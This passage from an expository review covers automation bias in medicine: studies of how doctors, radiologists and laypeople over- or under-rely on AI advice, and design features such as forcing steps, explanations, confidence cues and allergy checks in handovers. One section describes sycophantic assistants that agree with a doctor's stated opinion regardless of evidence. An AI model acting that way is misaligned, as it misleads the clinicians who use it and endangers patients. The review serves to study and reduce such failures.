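One possible reason is that an explanation can make a wrong answer as convincing as a right one. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this with 257 medical students and found that explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. Students who learned the correct diagnosis each time might notice which explanations to doubt.

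But the pattern Berger and colleagues found is a correlation. None of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the studies that gave it may have differed from the others in ways that also affected the results. The direction of the effect held when Berger and colleagues checked the factors from the 2024 review one at a time, but they could not rule out other differences. The estimate for explanations with feedback rests on only 24 effect sizes, and its interval includes zero.

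Data from one of the papers with feedback also suggest that people had not learned to catch the AI's mistakes. This paper supplied 36 of the 98 effect sizes with feedback, from tasks on beer reviews, Amazon reviews and questions from a law school admission test. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, re-analysed the earlier paper's data on 1,621 people. On average, people with AI beat both people alone and the AI alone, but on every question the AI got wrong, they did worse than people without it.

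The formula shows how both can be true. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, and people keep 97% of its right answers and correct 30% of its mistakes. They will be right 83.6% of the time, more often than the AI alone. This holds even if they would have correctly answered half of the questions the AI gets wrong had they worked without it. Synergy therefore doesn't show that people are free of automation bias. Synergy can also disappear if the AI starts making more mistakes, since people may go on accepting its answers just as often.

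Most trials could not show whether people improve with practice. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 papers on randomised trials of help from algorithms. Only 51 accounted for how people change as they keep using an algorithm.

### Doctors who kept to a wrong classification

Two experiments published in July 2026 suggest that seeing outcomes may not be enough. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked doctors to treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. In fact, the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups. The doctors decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

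In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 doctors, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the doctors rated how well the drug worked in each group on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
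| Experiment 1: average rating of the drug | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: average rating of the drug | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the doctors' choices made the classification look right. At the average treatment rates, a doctor would see about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover and about 14 of the others, because she had treated more of the first group. To discover the error, she would have to compare the treated patients in the two groups, who recovered at the same rate. In the second experiment, a doctor would have to compare treated with untreated patients, but she had left few of the "highly sensitive" ones untreated.

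These experiments do not directly contradict Berger and colleagues. In the studies they reviewed, feedback usually gave people the correct answer, whereas the doctors learned only whether each patient recovered and received no explanations. Doctors in real clinics often get this less informative kind of feedback, and it may arrive weeks later or not at all. They may therefore need someone to compare the results for them.

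The task was artificial, because the doctors knew nothing about the patients except the AI's label. Nobody told them whether the system had been tested, so they may reasonably have assumed that it had. People often overrate a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway, and there was no group without labels for comparison, so the AI may not explain why the ratings in the second experiment were so high. It does explain the difference in ratings between the two groups of patients.

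Doctors may resist bad advice better when they can draw on their own knowledge. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, experienced primary care doctors were less likely than medical students to defer to an AI's wrong diagnosis. The doctors in the July experiments had no such knowledge because the disease was invented.

### When radiologist and AI read the same X-ray

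People can also misuse good advice by giving it the wrong weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked 227 radiologists to estimate how likely patients' chest X-rays were to show particular abnormalities. They varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI's estimate, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI, a model from 2019, used only the X-ray. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

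The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw the AI's estimates, they moved their own closer to them but became no more accurate on average. Having the clinical history, however, reduced their average error by 4%. Their estimates could also add useful information to the AI's. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the AI scored 0.85, and an ideal combination of its estimates with the radiologists' would have scored 0.88.

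Agarwal and colleagues found two errors that explain why radiologists using AI did not outperform the better of the two alone. The radiologists gave the AI's estimate only about a quarter of the weight that independent evidence of the same strength would deserve. They also treated it as independent of their own estimate, although both came partly from the same image.

Suppose that one patient in ten has a condition, and that a shadow on the X-ray raises the probability to 50%. The radiologist sees the shadow and estimates 50%. The AI also estimates 50%. If the AI based its estimate on separate evidence, the two findings together raise the probability to 90%. If it was responding only to the same shadow, the probability is still 50%. A radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence, but gives it a quarter of the weight such evidence deserves, will estimate about 63%, which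 is too low in the first case and too high in the second.

The AI's advice improved the radiologists' estimates when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and made them worse when the AI was unsure. On average, these effects cancelled out. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found that people gave too much weight to their own first assessment, even though the AI was often more accurate.

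The same person can give an AI too little weight in some cases and show automation bias in others. The radiologist in the example changes her judgment too little when the AI has found something new, yet follows it when she should not change her judgment at all. Telling her to trust the AI more would help in the first case and do harm in the second.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, given how radiologists actually used the AI, most cases should go to either the AI or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with AI. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's assessment with their own, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI. RSNA reports that Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, and the physician Eric Topol have also argued for separating the roles of AI and radiologists. Training might be another solution, since 48% of the radiologists improved on average with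 the AI.

### Two people who rely on one tool

A second person can catch the first one's mistakes, but less reliably if both use the same AI. If two readers each miss 20% of cancers, and their misses are independent, together they miss 20% of 20%, or 4%.

Now give both readers a tool that misses 10% of cancers. Each reader misses 60% of the cancers that the tool misses and 5% of the rest. Each reader's total falls to

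0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 10.5%

The share that both miss is

0.10 × 0.60² + 0.90 × 0.05² = 3.8%

With the tool, each reader misses about half as many cancers, but the pair has hardly improved. If their misses had been independent, together they would have missed only 1.1% of cancers. The second reader catches 80% of the first reader's misses when they work without the tool, but only 64% when they use it, because most of the first reader's misses are then cancers that the tool also missed.

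This calculation still assumes that the readers' misses are independent once we know whether the tool found the cancer. They will miss more of the same cancers if some of those the tool misses are hard for anyone to see, or if the second reader knows that the first found nothing. If both readers missed exactly the same 60% of the tool's misses, the pair would miss about 6.2% of all cancers, more than without the tool. The pair does worse than without the tool once the share of the tool's misses that both readers also miss exceeds about 38%. That share is 36% if their misses are independent.

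Real readers also find some of the same cancers difficult without AI, so the 4% is optimistic. But testing one reader at a time can still greatly overstate how much a tool helps a team. If only one reader used the tool and the other's misses were independent, the pair would miss 10.5% of 20%, or 2.1% of cancers. That is better than if both or neither used it, though the benefit would be smaller if the tool mainly missed cancers that people find hard to see.

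### What people add to a stronger model

As AI improves, people have fewer mistakes to correct. GPT-4 already outscored doctors on written cases in an early trial. *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* (EMARKETER, August 2026) describes an article in which the investor Vinod Khosla, the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel and others argue that keeping doctors involved in decisions may eventually make the results worse.

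The formula shows how this could happen, but a person who used all the available information correctly would never lower the average accuracy. If she had nothing to add, she would accept the AI's answer. To do better than the AI, she has to know something it does not, or make different mistakes and be able to tell whose answer is right.

The model in the X-ray experiment lacked the patients' clinical histories. A hospital could give such records to a newer model, which would shrink the doctors' advantage. Other facts are not in any record until somebody examines the patient or asks the right question. A doctor may therefore contribute more by finding out that a patient has stopped taking a medicine, and telling the AI, than by judging the AI's diagnosis afterwards.

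People can make this kind of contribution more easily in a conversation with an AI than when they can only accept or reject its advice. Riedl and Weidmann also studied 667 people who answered questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with an AI. People alone were right 55.5% of the time and GPT-4o alone 71%, and people working with GPT-4o did better than both. People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone. Those who were better at working out what the AI knew gained more, even though they were no better at answering the questions alone. They seem to have known what to ask for and what to supply, like members of a team with good transactive memory. With newer models, people would probably have less to add on questions like these.

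People and AI can also make different mistakes when they have the same facts. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined how radiologists used AI in practice to detect blood clots in the lungs. Follow-up scans were more likely to support the radiologists when they diagnosed a clot the AI had not flagged than when they rejected one it had flagged. The radiologists may therefore have added more by finding clots the AI missed than by overruling its positive results. However, doctors choose which patients to scan again, so the scans may not represent all the disagreements.

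A stronger model can also help people most when it disagrees with them. In *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions*, Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that an algorithm can be better than doctors only if it sometimes contradicts them. But doctors do not know how to use advice that conflicts with their beliefs, even when it could lead them to the right answer.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models what happens as AI improves but people keep treating its advice as independent of their own knowledge. If people and the AI have little information in common, people with AI do best at first, and AI alone does best later. With more overlap, a weak AI makes people worse, a better one helps them, and a still better one does best alone. With a lot of overlap, people should work without the AI until it is good enough to replace them.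 AI alone eventually does best in all three cases because the people in the model never learn to use it better. If they did, or if they kept finding facts that the AI could not get, working together could remain worthwhile for longer.

The AI that is most accurate alone may therefore not be the best one to work with a person. Suppose a doctor is wrong in 20 of 100 cases. One model is wrong in eight, all of which she also gets wrong, so she can do no better than accept all its answers. Another model is wrong in ten cases, but she would get all ten right. Together they could get all 100 cases right, but they would disagree in 30, and she would have to decide more than 22 of those correctly to beat the first model working alone.

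## Design features that help people catch the machine's errors

A doctor using an AI system needs a way to find out which of them is right when they disagree, and she may need a reason to look again when they agree. Designers have tried making people think before they see the AI's answer, having the AI explain its answer, and showing how likely the answer is to be correct. The results are mixed. The features that helped most gave people something specific to check and made checking easier than redoing the whole task.

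### A pause or a question before the answer

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that interrupts someone who might otherwise accept an answer without thinking. Doctors and pilots used such steps long before AI. For example, a doctor might have to name a second possible diagnosis before settling on the first.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing steps in an online experiment and analysed results from 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong a quarter of the time. Some people saw its advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to choose an answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice.

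| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Advice after a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Questions the AI got right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The last row is calculated from the other two. When the AI was wrong, people did much better with a forcing step than without one, but still much worse than people who had no AI. Across all questions, the forcing steps made no difference. They may have led people to reject some good advice as well as bad, although the gap between 72% and 67% could be due to chance. If the gap is real, forcing steps would raise overall accuracy in this task only if the AI were wrong more than about one time in five. A hospital might still want them with a more accurate AI whose rare mistakes were dangerous enough.

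The three steps did about equally well, so a pause may be enough, and people may not need to commit to an answer. People rated the system slightly more complex with a forcing step (2.95 out of 5) than without one (2.64). Those who trusted the AI more, or liked using the system more, tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a team could choose badly if it picks a tool by how much its members like it.

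Later tests have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI advice about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The steps were least effective for people who enjoy effortful thinking less. *Who Does What?*, an article on the roles people give language models, notes that forcing steps have made automation bias worse in some research. But *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study of diabetes prediction in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced overreliance and made decisions more accurate.

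Prior knowledge may explain some of this variation. Sánchez notes that gaps in knowledge contribute about as much to diagnostic errors as biased thinking does, and that training aimed only at bias has had inconsistent results. A pause helps only people who know enough to recognise the mistake when they look carefully. Sánchez still recommends that doctors form their own hypotheses before consulting an AI, but presents this as a proposal rather than a finding from trials. Everett and colleagues found no clear difference in doctors' overall scores between consulting the AI first and consulting it second.

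### Questions about the AI's plan

AI systems that carry out long tasks often start by listing the steps they will take. Reading this plan should take less time than checking the finished work, but people may accept a plausible plan as readily as a plausible answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether questions about a plan help people find its mistakes.

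In July and August 2025, 214 people reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for five tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step, which their drafts repeated. One group had to identify assumptions behind the steps. Another had to choose the most important step and consider what would happen if it changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

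People who looked for assumptions overlooked the fewest errors, and those who considered changes overlooked the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the group that was asked no questions. The paper's abstract says the assumption questions reduced overreliance, which is a stronger claim than this comparison supports.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, seems to show the opposite. In it, the odds of accurate feedback were less than half as high with the assumption questions as with no questions. But this analysis also shows people doing better on the plans with errors, while the raw figures show them doing worse. The researchers may have accidentally reversed right and wrong in one of the analyses. If the mistake is in the adjusted analysis, its result, once corrected, would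 be good evidence that the assumption questions work.

Interviews with another 12 people suggest how such questions could help. Five went straight to the draft and paid little attention to the plan, and three used the plan only as something to refer back to. The questions led people to look at steps they had skipped, and often to return to the source material. The four groups in the main experiment reported similar mental effort overall, so the questions did not seem to make the work much harder. People who answered both kinds of question rated them most helpful, but did not find significantly more errors than the other groups.

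Akgun and Toker found a related pattern in a survey of 891 students in the United States and Türkiye. Students who reworked an AI's output instead of accepting it as given were more likely to report having thought critically about it. But students were asked only whether they had thought critically at any point during the task, and reworking a text already involves some thought about its quality. The survey therefore cannot show that making people edit a draft would help them find more mistakes.

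### Why many explanations do not help

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2020) found that people mostly did not distinguish an AI's good explanations from its bad ones when deciding which to accept. Riedl and Weidmann later re-analysed the data from this experiment. About 100 people in each group judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were favourable, or answered 20 questions from a law school admission test. Everyone with the AI saw its answer and a percentage showing its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted text in the review or a short argument for the AI's answer to the test question.

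On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when the AI also highlighted words that supported its answer. No type of explanation significantly improved on showing just the answer and confidence in any of the tasks. Some participants judging beer reviews saw phrases highlighted by one of the researchers instead, but these did no better than the AI's own highlights. Explanations of the AI's answer tended to help when the answer was right and hurt when it was wrong, as Khanna and colleagues later found with medical students.

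Bansal and colleagues also tried a more balanced explanation, which highlighted evidence for the AI's second choice as well as its first when its confidence was low. People agreed with these low-confidence answers less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve. They still had to work out which answer was right, and the AI was also sometimes wrong when its confidence was high.

Explanations did no better with clinicians. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants why patients in written cases were struggling to breathe. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Each case included a chest X-ray, and some also included estimates from either a standard AI model or one the researchers had deliberately biased. Half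 the clinicians also saw an image showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

| | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to the clinicians' accuracy of 73.0% without AI. Explanations recovered only 2.3 of the points lost to the biased model, and even that could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Yet University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that some of the explanation images showed the model was using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To use this clue, a clinician had to realise that the highlighted bone had nothing to do with the diagnosis, distrust the estimate, and then read the X-ray anyway,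 so the explanation saved her little work even when she understood it.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a similar result with 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% accurate with an AI's answers, and 88.5% accurate when the AI also highlighted the parts of the scan that had influenced its answers. The last increase was not statistically significant.

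### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking against the likely benefit. If using an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task alone, they have little reason to use it. The researchers tested this with mazes because they could vary a maze's difficulty without changing how its explanation worked.

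Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, the software also highlighted the AI's route. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so these participants could reject the answer as soon as they saw the route cross the wall.

In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted route made no clear difference in small or medium mazes. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers and got more mazes right. Checking whether a line crosses a wall takes much less effort than searching a maze that size, but about as much as finding the exit of a small one.

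A second experiment gave people the same route in words, such as "left, left, up, right". They accepted more wrong answers than people with the highlighted route, and about as many as people with no explanation. The words were enough to check the answer, but people had to trace each step on the maze. In a third experiment, the line showing the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. The group was small, but the result is plausible because the software had practically done the checking for them.

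*AI Watchdog* reports that people accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw partial solutions than when they saw no explanation, and fewer still when they saw complete solutions. Designers might show only part of an explanation so that people have to think about the rest, but this result suggests that people need help with checking more than they need extra work.

The mazes were an unusually favourable test because every wrong answer came with a visible fault. But an AI can explain a wrong diagnosis without contradicting anything in the patient's record. A quotation from the record is easier to check than such an explanation. If an assistant writes that a patient's kidney function has fallen and shows the two test results beside the sentence, a doctor can compare them in seconds. She may have to reread the record to check four paragraphs on why the kidneys are probably failing.

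### Explaining a diagnosis step by step

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, report a better result for explanations. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from scans and short descriptions. One group worked without AI. The others saw one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a single diagnosis explained step by step. Radiologists with the step-by-step explanation were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those given little or no explanation.

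Spitzer and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that seeing GPT-4's reasoning helped radiologists find and correct its mistakes. Radiologists followed wrong advice about 30% of the time with the step-by-step explanation, and between 25% and 31% of the time with little or no explanation. Part of the radiologists' gain with step-by-step explanations came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, compared with 75% when they asked only for a diagnosis.

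The group given step-by-step explanations still did better after the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. But among only the cases that GPT-4 got entirely right or entirely wrong in every format, the step-by-step explanations had no significant advantage. This comparison left out many cases, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

The list of five produced the most worrying behaviour. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time. The wrong answers came from different cases in each format, so some may have been harder to recognise than others. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named possibilities can look complete, so people stop considering anything else. A patient or meeting summary that leaves something out could have the same effect.

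### How sure the AI is, and how sure it sounds

A language model assigns probabilities to the answers it could give, and these can indicate how likely it is to be right, but users normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of this information gets lost. People read a model's answers and explanations for general-knowledge and exam questions, then estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now old.

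Given a right answer and a wrong one from the same model, the models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time. People's estimates were higher for it only 59% to 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' mistakes that the models' explanations did not convey.

Steyvers and colleagues then varied the wording and length of the explanations. People trusted answers less when the text began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure". They also trusted longer explanations more, but the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. With GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one 34. An assistant that writes at length about everything may therefore lead people to trust it more than its accuracy justifies.

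The researchers next simulated an assistant whose wording matched its internal confidence, by keeping only the ratings where it happened to do so. People's estimates became more accurate, but their own answers to the exam questions did not improve, because most participants knew too little about the subjects to do better than the AI. When participants rejected the AI's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI had been right on 39% of those questions. People who cannot resolve the doubt an AI expresses need to be able to ask a colleague or order a test.

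Someone with the right knowledge can use a confidence figure to decide where to look. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, the AI made eight mistakes in each set of 50 reviews, and a person who checked only the 25 reviews with the lowest confidence figures would have seen seven of those mistakes. The eighth had a high confidence figure, which might have discouraged the person from checking it. Akgun and Toker cite a survey in which people with more confidence in an AI's ability reported less critical thinking, while people with more confidence in their own ability reported more.

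### A warning from other models

A model may also be confidently wrong, so another approach is to have different models rate its answer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 72 doctors who had been through AI training. Each doctor assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

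Half of the doctors saw only the recommendations. The rest also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a score and a coloured traffic light. The score averaged ratings from three language models of different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The case-by-case rating is probably more useful than the other cue, though the trial did not test them separately. A traffic light can direct attention to particular cases, much as the red alerts did in Nairobi, whereas the word "Verify" appeared beside every instruction in Skitka's cockpit experiment. But half of the recommendations in this trial contained serious errors, so warnings could help these doctors far more than they would help doctors using a more accurate assistant.

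A hospital that used this method would have to run three more models for each case and deal with false warnings. The ratings would also fail where all the models make the same mistake. Models from different companies may be less likely to share mistakes than several copies of one model, but none can detect a fact that is missing from all their training data and input.

Links to sources let people check an AI's claims, if they open the links. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which explanations and clickable sources affected how much people trusted an AI. That alone does not show that links help people catch errors, since links could also make a false statement look well supported. A link to the exact sentence in a patient's notes should be more useful than a link to a 40-page guideline, for the same reason that the highlighted route worked better than written directions.

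### When the assistant agrees with its user

A *sycophantic* AI tends to agree with its users whether or not they are right, so its agreement is a weaker check on their judgment. If a doctor tells an AI assistant that she suspects pneumonia and then asks what it thinks, she cannot be sure whether its answer reflects the patient's symptoms or her suggestion.

In Everett's trial, the doctors' own diagnoses seemed to influence the AI's. This may have been reasonable rather than flattery, because a doctor's opinion is also evidence, and a sensible colleague might give it some weight.

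Sycophancy also complicates the advice to form an opinion before consulting an AI. Forming one first protects the doctor's judgement from the AI's influence, but if she types her opinion into the conversation, the AI's judgement is no longer independent of hers. Software could avoid this by withholding her answer from the AI until it has given its own, and she could still ask about a particular idea afterwards.

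Before using an assistant, a hospital can test whether it changes its answers to agree with the doctor. Staff would give it the same cases several times, with a correct opinion from the doctor, a wrong one or none, and count how often its answer changed. They would also need to watch doctors use it, because its behaviour matters most when it affects their decisions. In daily work, people can reduce the problem by asking more neutral questions, such as "Which allergies are in the record?" instead of "He has no allergies, does he?", which makes the assistant more likely to agree.

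### Who checks, and what they check against

These features help one person at a screen. A team also has to decide who sees the AI's output, who is responsible for checking it, and how to test whether the checks work. The table separates arrangements that researchers have tried in the cases described earlier from those that researchers or doctors have proposed.

| Arrangement | Tried or proposed | Main weakness |
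|---|---|---|
| A second person watches the same aid | Tried: Skitka's pairs missed about as many events as people working alone | Both people may rely on the aid |
| The team decides before it sees the AI's advice | Tried with 17 patients in Mainz, where one decision changed | People may be reluctant to reopen a decision |
| Staff see how often they leave alerts unresolved | Tried in Nairobi together with coaching, and unresolved red alerts became less common | Staff may follow bad alerts to improve their figures |
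| Staff regularly work without the tool | Proposed for plant operators and endoscopists | Some patients do not get the tool's help |
| The hospital regularly tests the AI on a fixed set of cases | Proposed for mammography | Does not test the people who use it |
| Managers plant errors in the AI's output | Researchers do this in experiments; using it in daily work is a proposal | Staff may miss one and act on it |

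Planted errors would measure how often people catch a mistake they haven't been warned about, which ordinary records rarely show. They might also keep people alert, but Bainbridge warned that deliberate failures can make people stop trusting the machine. For a ward, planted errors are safest in training exercises. In real work, someone would have to watch each one and correct it before it could affect a patient.

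A few planted errors also give only a rough estimate of how many errors a team catches. If staff catch 12 out of 20, the best estimate is that they catch 60% of such errors, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. A ward that planted one error a month would need 20 months to get even this estimate. Several wards could pool their results, or staff could work through many cases in one training session, although they would probably be more watchful there than on an ordinary night.

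Tracking how often staff overrule the AI takes less work, because the software can record it automatically. But someone still has to review a sample of cases to find out who was right. The sample should include answers that staff accepted and cases where the AI raised no alert, because reviewing only overruled answers would never reveal a mistake that everyone missed.

People also need to know which part of the check is theirs. Two nurses who are both "responsible for the summary" may each assume that the other has compared it with the record. A ward could adapt the airline crews' cross-check of landing speeds, with one nurse reading out the allergies from the record while the other checks them against the summary. Because the nurses would be using different sources, they would be less likely to both miss the same omission.

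### An allergy missing from a handover

Suppose an AI assistant listens to an evening nurse's handover on a hospital ward, reads the patients' records, and writes a summary for the night nurse. One patient is allergic to penicillin, but the summary leaves this out. Later that night, a doctor who, like the nurse, has read only the summary prescribes a penicillin antibiotic.

Several of the features above would not help the night nurse notice that the summary leaves out the allergy. She could open the source of every sentence and find each one correct. A confidence figure beside each sentence would not help either, because no sentence mentions the allergy. She cannot write her own version first, since she has not met the patient. A second model could catch the omission only if it read the record or heard the handover, not just the summary.

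Three design choices could make a difference:

- **Where the allergy line comes from.** The assistant can decide what to mention, or every summary can have an allergy line that ordinary software copies from the record. If the record is empty, the line should read "not recorded", because "none" would give false reassurance.
- **When the evening nurse checks.** She can approve a finished summary, or she can list each patient's allergies before she sees it, and the software can point out any that are missing. She may know about an allergy that the patient mentioned only that afternoon.
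- **What the night nurse checks against.** She can rely on the summary, or she can ask the patient about allergies before giving a new medicine.

To see how these choices might add up, suppose 100 summaries each omit an allergy. In 80 cases the allergy is in the record, and in the other 20 only the evening nurse and the patient know about it. Suppose the nurse notices 30% of the omissions when she reads a finished summary, but remembers 70% of the allergies when she lists them first. Suppose also that staff notice 90% of the allergies shown on the fixed line, and that asking the patient reveals 60% of those still missed.

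| Design | Allergies still missed, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The evening nurse approves a finished summary | 70 |
| The summary also has an allergy line copied from the record | 20 |
| The evening nurse also lists allergies before seeing the summary | 8 |
| The night nurse also asks the patient | 3 |

These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that the checks fail independently. On a very busy night, both nurses might skip their checks, and more allergies would be missed. A ward with poor records would gain more from the evening nurse's list than from the copied line. If only 20 of the 100 allergies were in the record, the copied line would still leave 57 missed, and the list would reduce this to 25.

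The copied line takes the nurses almost no time, but the list adds eight minutes to the handover if the evening nurse needs 20 seconds for each of 24 patients. She may start copying the previous day's list to save time. The ward could limit the list to new patients and those whose treatment has changed, though it would then miss an allergy that another patient had only just mentioned. To find out which designs are worth the time, researchers could test them in simulated handovers, remove an allergy from some summaries, and count how many teams notice before the first dose.
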